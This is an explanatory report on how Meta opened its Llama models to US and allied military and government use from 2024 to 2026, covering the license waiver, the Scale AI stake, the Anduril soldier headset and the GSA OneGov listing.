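# Meta's AI deals with governments and the military, 2024 to 2026

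## How Meta opened Llama to military use, 2024 to mid-2025

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops Llama, a family of large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). Anyone can download Llama for free, but its terms of use forbid military work. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and for their counterparts in four allied countries. In 2025 it partnered with the defense company Anduril to build augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, and later offered Llama across the US federal government and to more allies. Over the same months Meta was reorganizing its AI work around "superintelligence", meaning AI that outdoes people at most mental tasks. These moves came close together and involved some of the same companies, but they began separately, in different parts of Meta.

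### Open weights and fine-tuning

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights behind ChatGPT and Claude to themselves. Customers send text to servers that run the model, so the company can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. Llama models are "open-weight", which means users can download the weights and run them on machines of their choosing. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on defense policy, draws this contrast. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers, the company cannot see what goes into a downloaded model or what comes out unless developers share it.

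Classified military networks have no connection to the public internet, so their users can't query a chatbot on a company's ordinary servers. A closed model can run on such a network only if its vendor agrees to install it there, but staff can copy an open model's weights onto the network and run it themselves. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, made this the company's selling point in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. He wrote that governments could host Llama at various levels of classification, and even run it on devices in the field, without passing sensitive data through another AI company.

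The other attraction is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. This changes the weights so that the model picks up the facts, vocabulary or habits in that data. An air force could, for example, train a model on years of its own repair logs to make it better at answering questions about its aircraft. An agency that has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model on secret material without showing that material to anyone outside. It also keeps the result, since Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives users ownership of the modifications they make.

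Meta and the US government both call Llama "open source", but many programmers from the older open-source movement object. Meyer (2024) explained in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Meta doesn't disclose Llama's training data and restricts what people may do with the models. Each of these puts Llama outside the definition of open-source AI issued by the Open Source Initiative, the body that oversees the term. In its own FAQ, Meta doesn't say directly whether Llama models are open source, only that they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

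### The license and the military ban

That license is generous in most respects. The Llama 4 version lets people use, copy, change and redistribute the models worldwide without paying royalties. Products must carry a "Built with Llama" notice. Any company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must get separate permission from Meta. The contract also includes an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. If a user breaks the policy, Meta may end the license, and the user must then delete the model.

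One entry on the list covers "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to US arms export rules. It appears under a heading about activities that risk death or injury, next to illegal weapons and drugs. The entry applies to any use "related to" the military, so on a plain reading it covers an army's spare-parts database as well as its targeting software. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* already had this ban, and the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats it.

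Meta can't monitor how a downloaded model is used, so it asks people to report violations of its policy by email. If the model were on a classified network, very few people would be in a position to report a violation.

### The November 2024 announcement

On November 4, 2024, the day before the US presidential election, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the companies that support them. The post named 14 partners, including defense firms such as Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Palantir and Anduril, and consultancies such as Deloitte and Booz Allen. It also named cloud and data companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, whose role was often to host the models on secure systems.

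Meta made the same offer to agencies and contractors in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance with the US. Clegg referred only to America's "closest allies" in his post, but a Meta spokesperson confirmed the four countries to Bloomberg, whose story NDTV ran as *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024). A company representative told the trade outlet Mobile World Live that the offer covered every Llama model and that Meta would consider requests from the US government to include other countries.

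Clegg mainly argued that open models would eventually converge on a global standard, as operating systems had with Linux and Android, and that finance, manufacturing and infrastructure everywhere would come to depend on it. China was investing heavily in its own open models, so he argued that the US and other democracies had an interest in making the standard American, and that wide adoption of Llama, including by the government, would help. He also cited more direct benefits, such as streamlining logistics, tracking terrorist financing and strengthening cyber defenses.

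The argument about standards supports spreading Llama better than it supports lifting a ban on military use, because a standard depends on how many developers build on it, and defense contractors are a small share of those. The exception makes more sense given that Meta's executives feared harsh regulation of open models, as two people with knowledge of the company told The New York Times in a report carried by the Deccan Herald. Those fears had grown days before, when Reuters reported that Chinese military-linked researchers had built on an old version of Llama. Meyer thought Meta had lined up too many partners for the announcement to be a hurried reply to that story, but read it as an attempt to head off the same kind of reaction. A government that runs its own defense software on Llama has a reason to hesitate before restricting similar models. Meta also had a commercial motive. On an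 earnings call the week before, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had talked about getting the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government.

The announcement's practical effect is harder to determine, because Meta gave permission for military use without reporting a sale or naming a defense agency that was already using the models. Its examples were of contractors' work. Meta said Oracle was building on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could diagnose faults faster and return planes to service sooner. It said Lockheed Martin had added Llama to its in-house AI platform for tasks like writing code and analyzing data. The most directly military example came from Scale AI, a data company that was fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities" and sold this work under the name Defense Llama.

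Bloomberg reported that Meta also gave up any say in how agencies would use the models. A spokesperson said the countries concerned were responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. Meta could hardly have promised more without on-site inspections, because agencies can run open-weight models on their own systems.

### A waiver for some

Bloomberg and The New York Times both described the move as an exception to the acceptable use policy, and the license texts support that description. The newest models when Clegg wrote were Llama 3.2, released on September 25 according to Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). The accompanying *Use Policy* bans military uses in the same words as before.

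Meta had a good opportunity to write its new position into the rules when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, five months after the announcement, with a new license and a new policy. Compared with the Llama 3 policy, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* adds US laws on biological and chemical weapons to the military clause and, elsewhere, a ban on removing safety measures. But it still bans military uses and espionage, with no exception for any government. In August 2026, Meta's website still showed the Llama 3 policy with its military clause intact.

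Meta waived the ban for chosen parties and kept it for everyone else. It is less clear how the waiver formally works. Clegg's post doesn't mention the use policy. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in about uses that the policy prohibits, and promises to consider them "on a case-by-case basis". Meta may have granted the waiver this way, but the FAQ is undated and could describe a procedure that Meta set up later.

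Because Meta granted a waiver instead of rewriting the clause, it decides which militaries may use Llama, with Washington's wishes in mind. A military that uses Llama without Meta's approval breaches the license. A rewritten clause would have given the same right to every defense ministry that met its terms. The waiver also allowed Meta to give the Pentagon access while still maintaining, as it told Reuters, that China's government had no authorization to use Llama for military purposes.

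### Hiring for Washington

By spring 2025 Meta was looking for people who knew how to get software into government agencies. Forbes reported that the company was recruiting former Pentagon and national security officials, according to the Indian trade site Storyboard18. In its job advertisements, Meta preferred candidates with active security clearances and experience at the Department of Defense. One job was to lead outreach to national security and foreign policy agencies on policy issues and on "adoption of our technologies", so it combined lobbying and sales. Another focused on the White House.

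The job advertisements are good evidence of what Meta wanted, but there is less evidence of actual hires. Forbes found at least one former federal official on LinkedIn who had spent more than a decade at a classified agency. It also reported that in January Meta had hired Francis Brennan, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to oversee communications in Washington, though that appointment was more political than military. Storyboard18 noted that nobody had publicly announced a formal contract between Meta and the Pentagon or the National Security Agency.

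### The Scale AI stake and Meta Superintelligence Labs

On June 12, 2025, Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hiring Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale had grown by supplying workers who labeled street photos for self-driving cars and later helped refine and test language models. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, noted that Wang had also courted the US government and won military contracts. Michael Kratsios, the head of Trump's science and technology office, had been a Scale executive between Trump's two terms.

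Scale's best-known military project was Thunderforge, a system to help commanders plan operations. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a prototype contract for it in March 2025, with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system combined Scale's AI agents with Anduril's Lattice software and language models from Microsoft. Scale was therefore willing to sell the Pentagon systems that ran on a competitor of Llama.

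Meta's investment in Scale AI does not seem to have given it a role in these contracts. The stake carries no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale remained an independent company under a new interim chief. Meta had already invested in Scale before the deal (Meyer, 2024). Meta said the deal would expand the companies' joint work on training data and bring in Wang to work on superintelligence, and neither purpose concerns defense. The remaining tie is through Wang, who went to work for Meta but kept his seat on the board of Scale, a defense contractor.

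On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg told staff that all of Meta's AI work would come under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang as chief AI officer. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025) gives the date, and Fortune (2025) published the full memo. The division combined the teams that built Meta's large models, its AI product teams and its long-standing research group, FAIR, with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Meta reorganized because of competition. Llama 4 had disappointed, Meta had repeatedly delayed its largest version, and, unlike its rivals, the company had no "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). In the memo, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" and did not mention governments or soldiers.

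Meta opened Llama to military use almost eight months before it created Meta Superintelligence Labs. Clegg's global affairs department announced the decision, and neither Clegg's post nor Kaplan's later one identifies the team that dealt with the agencies and contractors. Zuckerberg later moved the teams that built the models into Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the division inherited Llama and the permissions attached to it. By September 2025, when Meta offered Llama to federal agencies and further allies, the division was responsible for the models, although Meta had released them before creating it.

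The Anduril partnership has an even weaker connection. The two companies announced it on May 29, 2025, a month before the memo. Their press release, reprinted in COTS Journal as *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military*, says the partnership grew out of Meta's investments in Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses, and mentions the national security work with Llama as a precedent. In his memo, Zuckerberg praises Meta's AI glasses but does not move Reality Labs into the new organization.

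## The soldier's headset built with Anduril, May 2025 to late 2026

Meta and Anduril set out to replace a headset that soldiers didn't want to wear. In 2018 the US Army began the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) program to overlay digital information and night-vision images on a soldier's view. Microsoft led the work with a customized version of its HoloLens headset, as UploadVR notes, and the program had a planned value of up to $22 billion.

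### What went wrong with IVAS

Soldiers who tried early versions felt disoriented and complained of headaches, motion sickness, and eye and neck strain. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* describes 2022 Pentagon tests in which soldiers wearing IVAS 1.0 hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them than with their usual equipment. The Defense Department's inspector general warned the same year that the Army had never defined what level of user acceptance would count as success, and so risked spending nearly $22 billion on a system soldiers might not use.

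The Army kept buying the headsets. In July 2026, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* that the program had produced almost 10,000 units of versions 1.0 and 1.1, all now obsolete and bound for storage. The program ended with "no fielded capability", meaning the headset never became regular equipment. A month earlier, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* had used IVAS as an example of waste and put the program's cost at an estimated $1.8 billion.

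GAO blamed much of this on too little operational testing, meaning trials in realistic conditions. Version 1.0 went through such testing, and soldiers disliked it. The program produced version 1.1 without any operational testing. It also skipped a planned operational assessment of version 1.2, which in GAO's view still had the old problems with low light and weight. The Army also can't salvage parts from the first two versions, because their design doesn't allow major components to be swapped or upgraded separately.

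The Army gives a different reason for dropping version 1.2. A spokesperson told Task & Purpose that the roughly 400 prototypes had fixed the problems with low-light sensors and reliability well enough, but were "unaffordable to produce at scale". That would mean the successor needs a much lower price, whereas GAO's explanation implies that it needs a better design. Some soldiers used IVAS outside tests, telling Task & Purpose in August 2025 that they were wearing the headsets on patrols at the Mexican border.

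### The May 2025 partnership

In April 2025 the Army approved transferring Microsoft's IVAS contract to Anduril. On May 29 Anduril and Meta announced that they would "design, build, and field" a range of extended-reality products for the military. Extended reality, or XR, covers virtual reality, which replaces what the wearer sees, and augmented reality, which adds to it. By then the two companies had submitted a joint white paper for IVAS's successor program.

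The deal reunited Meta with Palmer Luckey, one of Anduril's founders. Luckey had also co-founded Oculus VR, a maker of gaming headsets, and sold it to Meta in 2014, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025). He left Meta in 2017 and started Anduril the same year. In the announcement, he said he was glad to be working with Meta "once again".

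Meta brought a decade of work on displays and wearable computers for consumers. Anduril brought the Army contract and Lattice, its software for combining data from many sensors and controlling drones and other machines. The companies' joint press release gives no further detail on how they divided the work.

The release says private capital had paid for the effort, "without taxpayer support". That was a fair description of the work up to May 2025, but four months later the Army agreed to pay Anduril $159 million for prototypes. The release also says the partnership would save the military billions of dollars by using components built for commercial products. Such components can cut costs because a company that sells glasses to the public can spread its development costs over many more buyers than the Army could supply. But IVAS also started from a commercial headset, and the Army still found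 version 1.2 too expensive. The release gives no unit price and no baseline for the savings, so nobody can check the figure yet.

### SBMC and EagleEye

People often confuse two Anduril headsets. The first is a prototype for Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), the Army program that replaced IVAS. Anduril announced its $159 million contract for the prototype in September 2025. The contract covers an initial prototyping period, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Anduril Awarded Contract to Redefine the Future of Mixed Reality*, which lists Meta as one of several partners, along with the chipmaker Qualcomm and the helmet maker Gentex. Meta's share of the money isn't public.

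The second is EagleEye, a family of helmets, visors and glasses that Anduril developed at its own expense and unveiled in October 2025. It has the same partners and most of the same functions. Anduril's release, reprinted by Frag Out! Magazine as *Anduril's EagleEye Puts Mission Command and AI Directly into the Warfighter's Helmet*, describes EagleEye as building on the SBMC work. Maher (2025), in *Anduril unveils EagleEye super soldier helmets for Army SBMC program*, reported four variants for different customers, one of them built for the Army. The SBMC prototype is therefore part of the EagleEye family, but most of the family has no Army contract. Anduril can sell EagleEye to anyone the US government permits. Majumdar, in *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*, reported that the company's Australian subsidiary was showing the helmet in Canberra in November 2025.

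Anduril leads a separate software effort for the Army, SBMC-Architecture, which connects headsets, radios and body-worn computers through Lattice. Anduril doesn't list Meta as a partner on it. Janes describes one prototype that connects Lattice to night-vision goggles made by L3Harris, a defense supplier. The Army could therefore adopt the software without adopting any display that Meta helped make.

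Anduril has two much larger Army contracts, but they have little to do with the headset, and their values don't show how much the Army has committed to the work with Meta. In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril an enterprise contract that allows up to $20 billion in future orders but is not itself a purchase. Fortune (2026) reported that it gathered some 120 to 130 existing orders under one agreement, and the U.S. Army (2026) described its purpose as consolidating how it buys Anduril's commercially available technology. In October 2026 Anduril won another contract, worth up to $1.8 billion, to expand the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system*).

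### How the headset works

The version that soldiers tried in summer 2026 has five wearable parts, which Anduril executive Quay Barnett described to reporters in August. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* gives the fullest account. The soldier looks through display glasses that Anduril developed with Meta and with Oakley's military brand, Standard Issue. A sensor bar with low-light and thermal cameras stays stowed during the day and folds down over the glasses at night. A small computer on the body processes the data, a battery powers the system, and a handheld or body-worn controller lets the soldier choose what to see.

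Lattice supplies much of what appears on the glasses. If a drone spots a vehicle behind a building, Lattice combines the drone's data with reports from other sensors and shares the vehicle's position over a radio network. The soldier's computer then works out where that position falls in the soldier's field of view, and the glasses draw a marker there. The same method can show where teammates are, including which floor of a building they are on, so the soldier doesn't have to match dots on a flat map to the street ahead.

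A soldier can also use the headset to send a drone somewhere, direct a ground robot or call for artillery. Anduril says that in a test with the Army, soldiers wearing Microsoft's IVAS 1.2 headset connected to Lattice gave orders to drones more than three kilometers away, without a dedicated drone pilot. The test is good evidence for the software but little evidence for the new hardware, which the soldiers weren't wearing.

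Barnett's team also reworked the controls, which soldiers had disliked on IVAS. A pressable dial replaces the old buttons. Holding it down briefly brings up basic information, and holding it longer brings up more detail. Letting go clears the view, which matters under fire. Barnett says some functions that used to take 21 clicks now take two. The full display weighs about 110 grams.

### Testing in 2026

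When the Army chose its SBMC contractors in September 2025, it expected the first prototypes in seven months, or by April 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Anduril, Rivet For IVAS Follow-On*. In June, Task & Purpose reported that Anduril had not yet produced a prototype. Around the start of August, soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment, an elite infantry unit, tried the system at Anduril's test site in Seattle.

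Barnett first told reporters that the company had "already delivered phase one systems" and put the number in the "low hundreds". Anduril then corrected him, saying that it still owned those systems and that they were not formal deliveries under the contract. The formal deliverable will be the next design, phase two. Anduril plans to deliver 170 phase two prototypes, and testing should begin in late January or early February 2027. Soldiers have used the headset in trials, but as of August the Army had not formally received one from Anduril.

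The design is changing to work better at night. Barnett said that the phase-one hardware was a good way to prove the display and the overall system, but that folding a sensor bar over glasses was not "the right solution for nighttime use". The government has approved a digital replacement, in which cameras will capture the scene and show it on 4K screens close to the eye. The screens can also show the markers and maps that soldiers see by day. Barnett expects a field of view about 70% wider than current night-vision equipment provides. Anduril has advertised 84 degrees for EagleEye's night vision, according to Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye's Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging*. By those two figures, existing goggles would have about 50 degrees.

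Meta's part in phase two is unclear. Barnett credited Meta and Oakley with helping to get the shape of the phase-one glasses right. The changes he described for phase two were to the night display and the cameras, and DefenseScoop's report mentions no role for Meta in either. Meta may well continue to supply technology for the daytime glasses, but the partnership announcement alone isn't enough to tell which parts of the new design are Meta's.

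In September 2025 Anduril had promised soldiers "superhuman perception". Its prototype had not yet met that standard at night, when IVAS had also disappointed, and Anduril deserves some credit for admitting this before production. The wider view and thermal imaging could be real gains, but the numbers and the account of the Ranger trial both come from Anduril. In August the company was still waiting for the Army's permission to publish the Rangers' feedback.

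Anduril also points to more than 260,000 hours of soldier input that it inherited from IVAS, but GAO faulted IVAS for failing to work that feedback into the design. *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Seck, 2026) sets Anduril's promises beside that finding. The Army shows signs of having learned from the criticism. Brigades are to try the IVAS 1.2 units continuously and report back, which GAO considers good practice, and the Army plans a modular design this time.

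Anduril's competitor Rivet, a startup in Washington, won a larger contract for the same program, worth $195 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Rivet's chief executive, David Marra, used to head the Microsoft team behind IVAS, and that the software company Palantir is among its investors. Rivet makes a pair of glasses with a small computer that the soldier carries. Defense One (2025) compared the glasses to something from a shopping mall, a partly intentional resemblance. According to Marra in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026), Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army by October 2026. DefenseScoop lists a third competitor, Elbit Systems of America, though Terrill counts only two contractors chosen in 2025.

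Barnett said the Army could choose between the competitors and award a production contract in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If testing of the phase-two design starts on time, the Army will have at least eight months with it before then. Anduril says it can already manufacture thousands of systems. GAO criticized the Army for buying IVAS in quantity before it had evidence from the field, so whether the Army tests the new headset before buying it in quantity will matter more than the factory's capacity.

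### Who decides on a strike

The headset would show soldiers where things are and also help them call in attacks. In MIT Technology Review in May 2026, James O'Donnell described a case in which a soldier sends out a drone, the system proposes a strike, and the chain of command must approve it. Anduril has shown that a soldier can send a drone from a headset, and its EagleEye release lists calling for fire (requesting an artillery or air attack) among the headset's functions. In a traditional call for fire, a soldier finds the target and describes it to whoever controls the guns. The biggest change would be that software recommends the attack and people judge the recommendation.

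A language model could help at several points, such as turning a spoken order into instructions for a drone or describing the options in words. Barnett told reporters that Anduril was spending its own money on voice control and that he saw great promise in "frontier models being body worn", meaning the most capable AI models running on equipment soldiers carry. This goes beyond what the Army originally asked for. He didn't say whose models he meant.

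The headset's language models need not be Meta's. The May 2025 release mentions Llama only as a precedent, and Anduril's releases on the SBMC contract and EagleEye don't mention it. Anduril could use another company's language model without changing the display technology it gets from Meta. It could also use Llama in a headset with no Meta hardware, because Meta's 2024 waiver covers Anduril.

Critics of such systems object that faster targeting weakens human judgment. An officer who receives a finished proposal has less reason to ask what else the vehicle might be, or whether to attack it at all. If proposals arrive quickly and are usually right, approving them becomes a habit. The officer may also be checking the proposal against the same Lattice picture that produced it, which would make the software's mistakes hard to notice. Rivet's plans would add another layer, since Marra imagines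 a soldier giving orders to an AI agent that commands the robots and drones.

Anduril replies that the system only makes proposals, which the chain of command must approve. This keeps a person responsible for the decision, which matters legally and morally. But it doesn't fully answer the critics, who worry about how carefully people will decide once software has framed the choice and set the pace. Approval protects against error only when the person approving has time to think and can check the proposal independently.

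Anduril makes a better argument when it points out in its SBMC release that a squad leader now has to piece together maps, radio messages and separate apps under fire. People make bad decisions that way too. A headset that shows where every teammate is could prevent soldiers from shooting at their own side, and live drone video could give a commander more information to check a proposal against. But Anduril sells the system mainly on speed. It opens the release with a passage of Army doctrine about making effective decisions faster than the enemy, and it complains of "precious seconds" lost.

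The Army can measure whether the decisions would be effective as well as fast. The 2022 tests of IVAS counted hits and timed engagements, and soldiers did worse on both measures with the headset. A useful trial of SBMC would mix mistaken strike proposals in with sound ones and count how many of the mistaken ones commanders rejected.

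## Llama for federal agencies and allied governments, September 2025 onward

On September 22, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, added Meta's Llama models to a purchasing program called OneGov. Unlike Anduril's work on the soldier's headset for the Army, this arrangement came with no contract with a stated value. The next day, Meta offered the models to more allies. Anyone could already download Llama for free, so the two announcements mainly gave governments reassurance and permission to use it.

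### What GSA did

GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 so the government could buy technology as a single customer. Agencies had been negotiating separately and, according to GSA's *OneGov FAQs* (2026), often paid different prices for the same products. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates terms with a supplier once, and agencies can order on those terms.

GSA had no price to bargain over for Llama, and Meta wrote in *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* that the arrangement "required no procurement negotiations". GSA instead checked that Llama met federal requirements, but didn't specify in its announcement which requirements it had checked or which versions had passed. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing service, said it would add the models to its list of approved AI tools, according to Babu's Reuters story, *Meta's Llama to be made available to US allies in Europe, Asia*.

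The check probably saves work, since each agency's lawyers would otherwise have to decide whether Llama's unusual license suits a federal user. But it gave civilian agencies no new rights. They could already download the models, because Llama's use policy bans military work but does not ban tasks like processing benefit claims or answering tax questions.

GSA did not announce any servers to run Llama, engineers to install it, or minimum order, and no agency committed to using the models. FedScoop's *Meta offers Llama AI models to government for free in GSA deal* noted that it wasn't clear how long Meta would keep Llama free. This uncertainty mainly affects future models, because the license for models already released charges no royalties and agencies can keep the copies they download.

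### What "free" leaves to pay

The larger Llama 4 model that Meta released has about 400 billion parameters, or individual weights. If an agency stores each parameter in one byte, the weights take up about 400 gigabytes (GB). A cheap disk can hold that much, but to answer at a useful speed the model has to be loaded into the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic.

Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, has 80 GB of memory. Five would hold the weights exactly, but the system also needs memory for every conversation in progress, so in practice the agency would use a standard server with eight chips and 640 GB. If it stored the parameters more precisely, at two bytes each, the weights would need 800 GB and would not fit on that server. Newer chips hold more, so an agency would need fewer, but still several.

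The agency also needs people to install the model, keep the servers running and test whether the answers are good enough. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) complained of limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Army officials told GAO that government buyers often underestimate the cost of AI because they overlook the infrastructure it needs over time.

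White House guidance also requires an agency official to authorize an AI system before the agency uses it, and GSA's check of Llama doesn't replace that step. The official has to consider the servers, the data and who has access to them, as well as the model.

An agency can avoid buying chips by renting a hosted copy of Llama. FedScoop reported that Amazon had received federal authorization earlier in 2025 to offer Meta's models in high-sensitivity government systems. An agency using that service would pay Amazon for the computing but would still pay Meta nothing.

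### The paid offers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a very different offer through OneGov the same month. For $0.42, a department or agency could give all its employees access to the company's Grok models for 18 months, until March 2027. GSA announced that xAI would also provide training and dedicated engineers to help agencies set the models up. For an agency with no suitable servers of its own, Grok at 42 cents was cheaper to start using than Llama at nothing.

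Such prices were introductory. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged agencies $1 for a year, and OpenAI told FedScoop that agencies would then have to pay for a full agreement or lose access. OpenAI's next offer took effect on October 1, 2026. GSA described it as a 27-month agreement with a 50% discount on tokens, the fragments of words that AI companies count to measure use. It has no access fee or minimum, so an agency that sends few requests pays little.

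Llama has no trial period that runs out, so an agency can build a service on it without wondering what the model will cost in two years. But the agency's own servers cost almost as much idle as busy, and many would sit idle. GSA officials told GAO that they preferred to pay by use for their chatbot platform because they didn't expect most employees to use it extensively.

GSA promised that Llama would let agencies build applications "at a lower cost". That is plausible for heavy, steady work, such as sorting millions of documents, because running a busy server can cost less than paying per token. It is much less plausible for an office whose staff ask a chatbot a few questions a week. Agencies whose data can't leave their own systems may want Llama regardless of cost.

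### The offer to allies

On September 23, Meta extended its national security exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions. Kaplan named 19 companies that would help bring Llama to them, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Palantir, Lockheed Martin and Anduril. As in 2024, Meta left open the possibility of adding more countries in consultation with the U.S. government.

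Neither Kaplan nor Babu named a ministry, armed force or institution among the newly added allies that had taken up the offer. The offer allowed allies to use Llama, and they could accept or ignore it without telling anyone.

Meta's license terms also limit the offer in Europe. Llama 4's use policy does not license multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals who live in the EU or companies whose main place of business is there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. The clause may not apply to a defense ministry, which is neither an individual nor a company, but it would stop a French or German contractor from adapting Llama 4 for its country's army without separate permission from Meta.

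The policy still lets people in the EU use products that others have built on the models, so a European ministry could use software built by an American partner. A European contractor could also use an older, text-only version of Llama. Kaplan didn't mention the restriction, so it is unclear whether Meta would waive it for European contractors, as it had waived the military ban.

### Who uses Llama

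Kaplan wrote that Llama had helped in developing tools for the US military. His one example was a pilot project Meta was working on with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, a logistics organization, to speed up routine repairs with AI and augmented or virtual reality. He didn't explain what Llama did in the pilot or report any results. Meta also says it helped send Llama to the International Space Station's research laboratory, though this was a demonstration rather than routine government work.

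Civilian employees could try Meta's models before the OneGov announcement. In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a site where agencies can test AI models from several companies. FedScoop reported that Meta was one of the first four suppliers, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. USAi's home page has since featured models from the other three but not Meta's, though Meta's may still be available on the site.

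Meta is also absent from GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), a May list with 21 entries. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* (the agency now calls AI "super intelligence") offered products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI, but not Llama.

Llama's absence doesn't mean that GSA withdrew its approval. The lists show what agencies can order and at what discount, and Llama is a free download with no order form or discount. The lists also have gaps; in February 2026 GSA left xAI off an earlier version of the page, although the 42-cent offer was in force. Still, an official who looked for an AI model on GSA's page in late 2026 wouldn't have found Llama.

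Agencies' inventories of their AI projects are a limited guide to Llama use because they don't always identify the model behind a project. The government-wide inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about twice as many as in 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GSA's inventory describes the problem each tool should solve, the type of AI and the stage of development. It names a few commercial products, such as Google's Gemini, but a tool listed as a "chatbot" could run on almost any model.

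The inventories are least informative about the military work that Meta's exception was meant to allow. To choose Pentagon projects to review, GAO had to consult a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Llama could be widely used on secret networks without the public knowing, but the public evidence consists of tests, demonstrations and contractors' products. No agency has publicly reported relying on Llama for routine work.

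### Where the Pentagon's money went

Two months before the OneGov announcement, the Pentagon awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to help it adopt advanced AI. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a task of several steps instead of answering one question.

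The same companies, apart from Anthropic, supply GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, until the company fell out with the Pentagon over limits on how Claude could be used.

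Llama's absence from the portal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Pentagon has cleared the portal's models for sensitive but unclassified data, while Llama's main attraction is that agencies can run it on classified networks. Even so, most defense employees would encounter chatbots at work through the portal, and Meta's competitors are already on it.

Scale AI, in which Meta holds 49%, has done better. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave it a $500 million contract to help sift through data and support decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). That was five times the size of Scale's September 2025 deal. Meta benefits as a shareholder if Scale grows, but the contract is Scale's and, as Thunderforge showed, needn't involve Llama.

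Meta doesn't appear to hold a comparable contract of its own. It wasn't one of the four companies chosen in July 2025, and the Army's headset contract belongs to Anduril. This is partly because the Pentagon was paying companies to develop and run AI systems for it, while Meta was giving away a model and leaving that work to others. Meta could still have smaller agreements, such as one covering the repair pilot.

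### From Llama to Muse

In a July 30, 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence," Zuckerberg warned of new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Eight weeks later, the company was promoting Llama's openness to the federal government. Zuckerberg was writing about future models, so the two positions are compatible, but agencies had reason to wonder whether Llama's successors would be open.

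The first successor wasn't. Meta unveiled Muse Spark in April 2026, as Fortune reported, and kept the weights to itself.

In June the government was reportedly asking Meta to share its AI models for review because of growing concern about security and safety (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). Officials can download Llama and test it in private without Meta's help, but they need the company's cooperation to examine a closed model, or an open one before its release.

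Meta then returned to open weights for some models. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that it came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. This is a significant change for military users because Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, so any country's armed forces can use Muse Glimmer without an exception from Meta.

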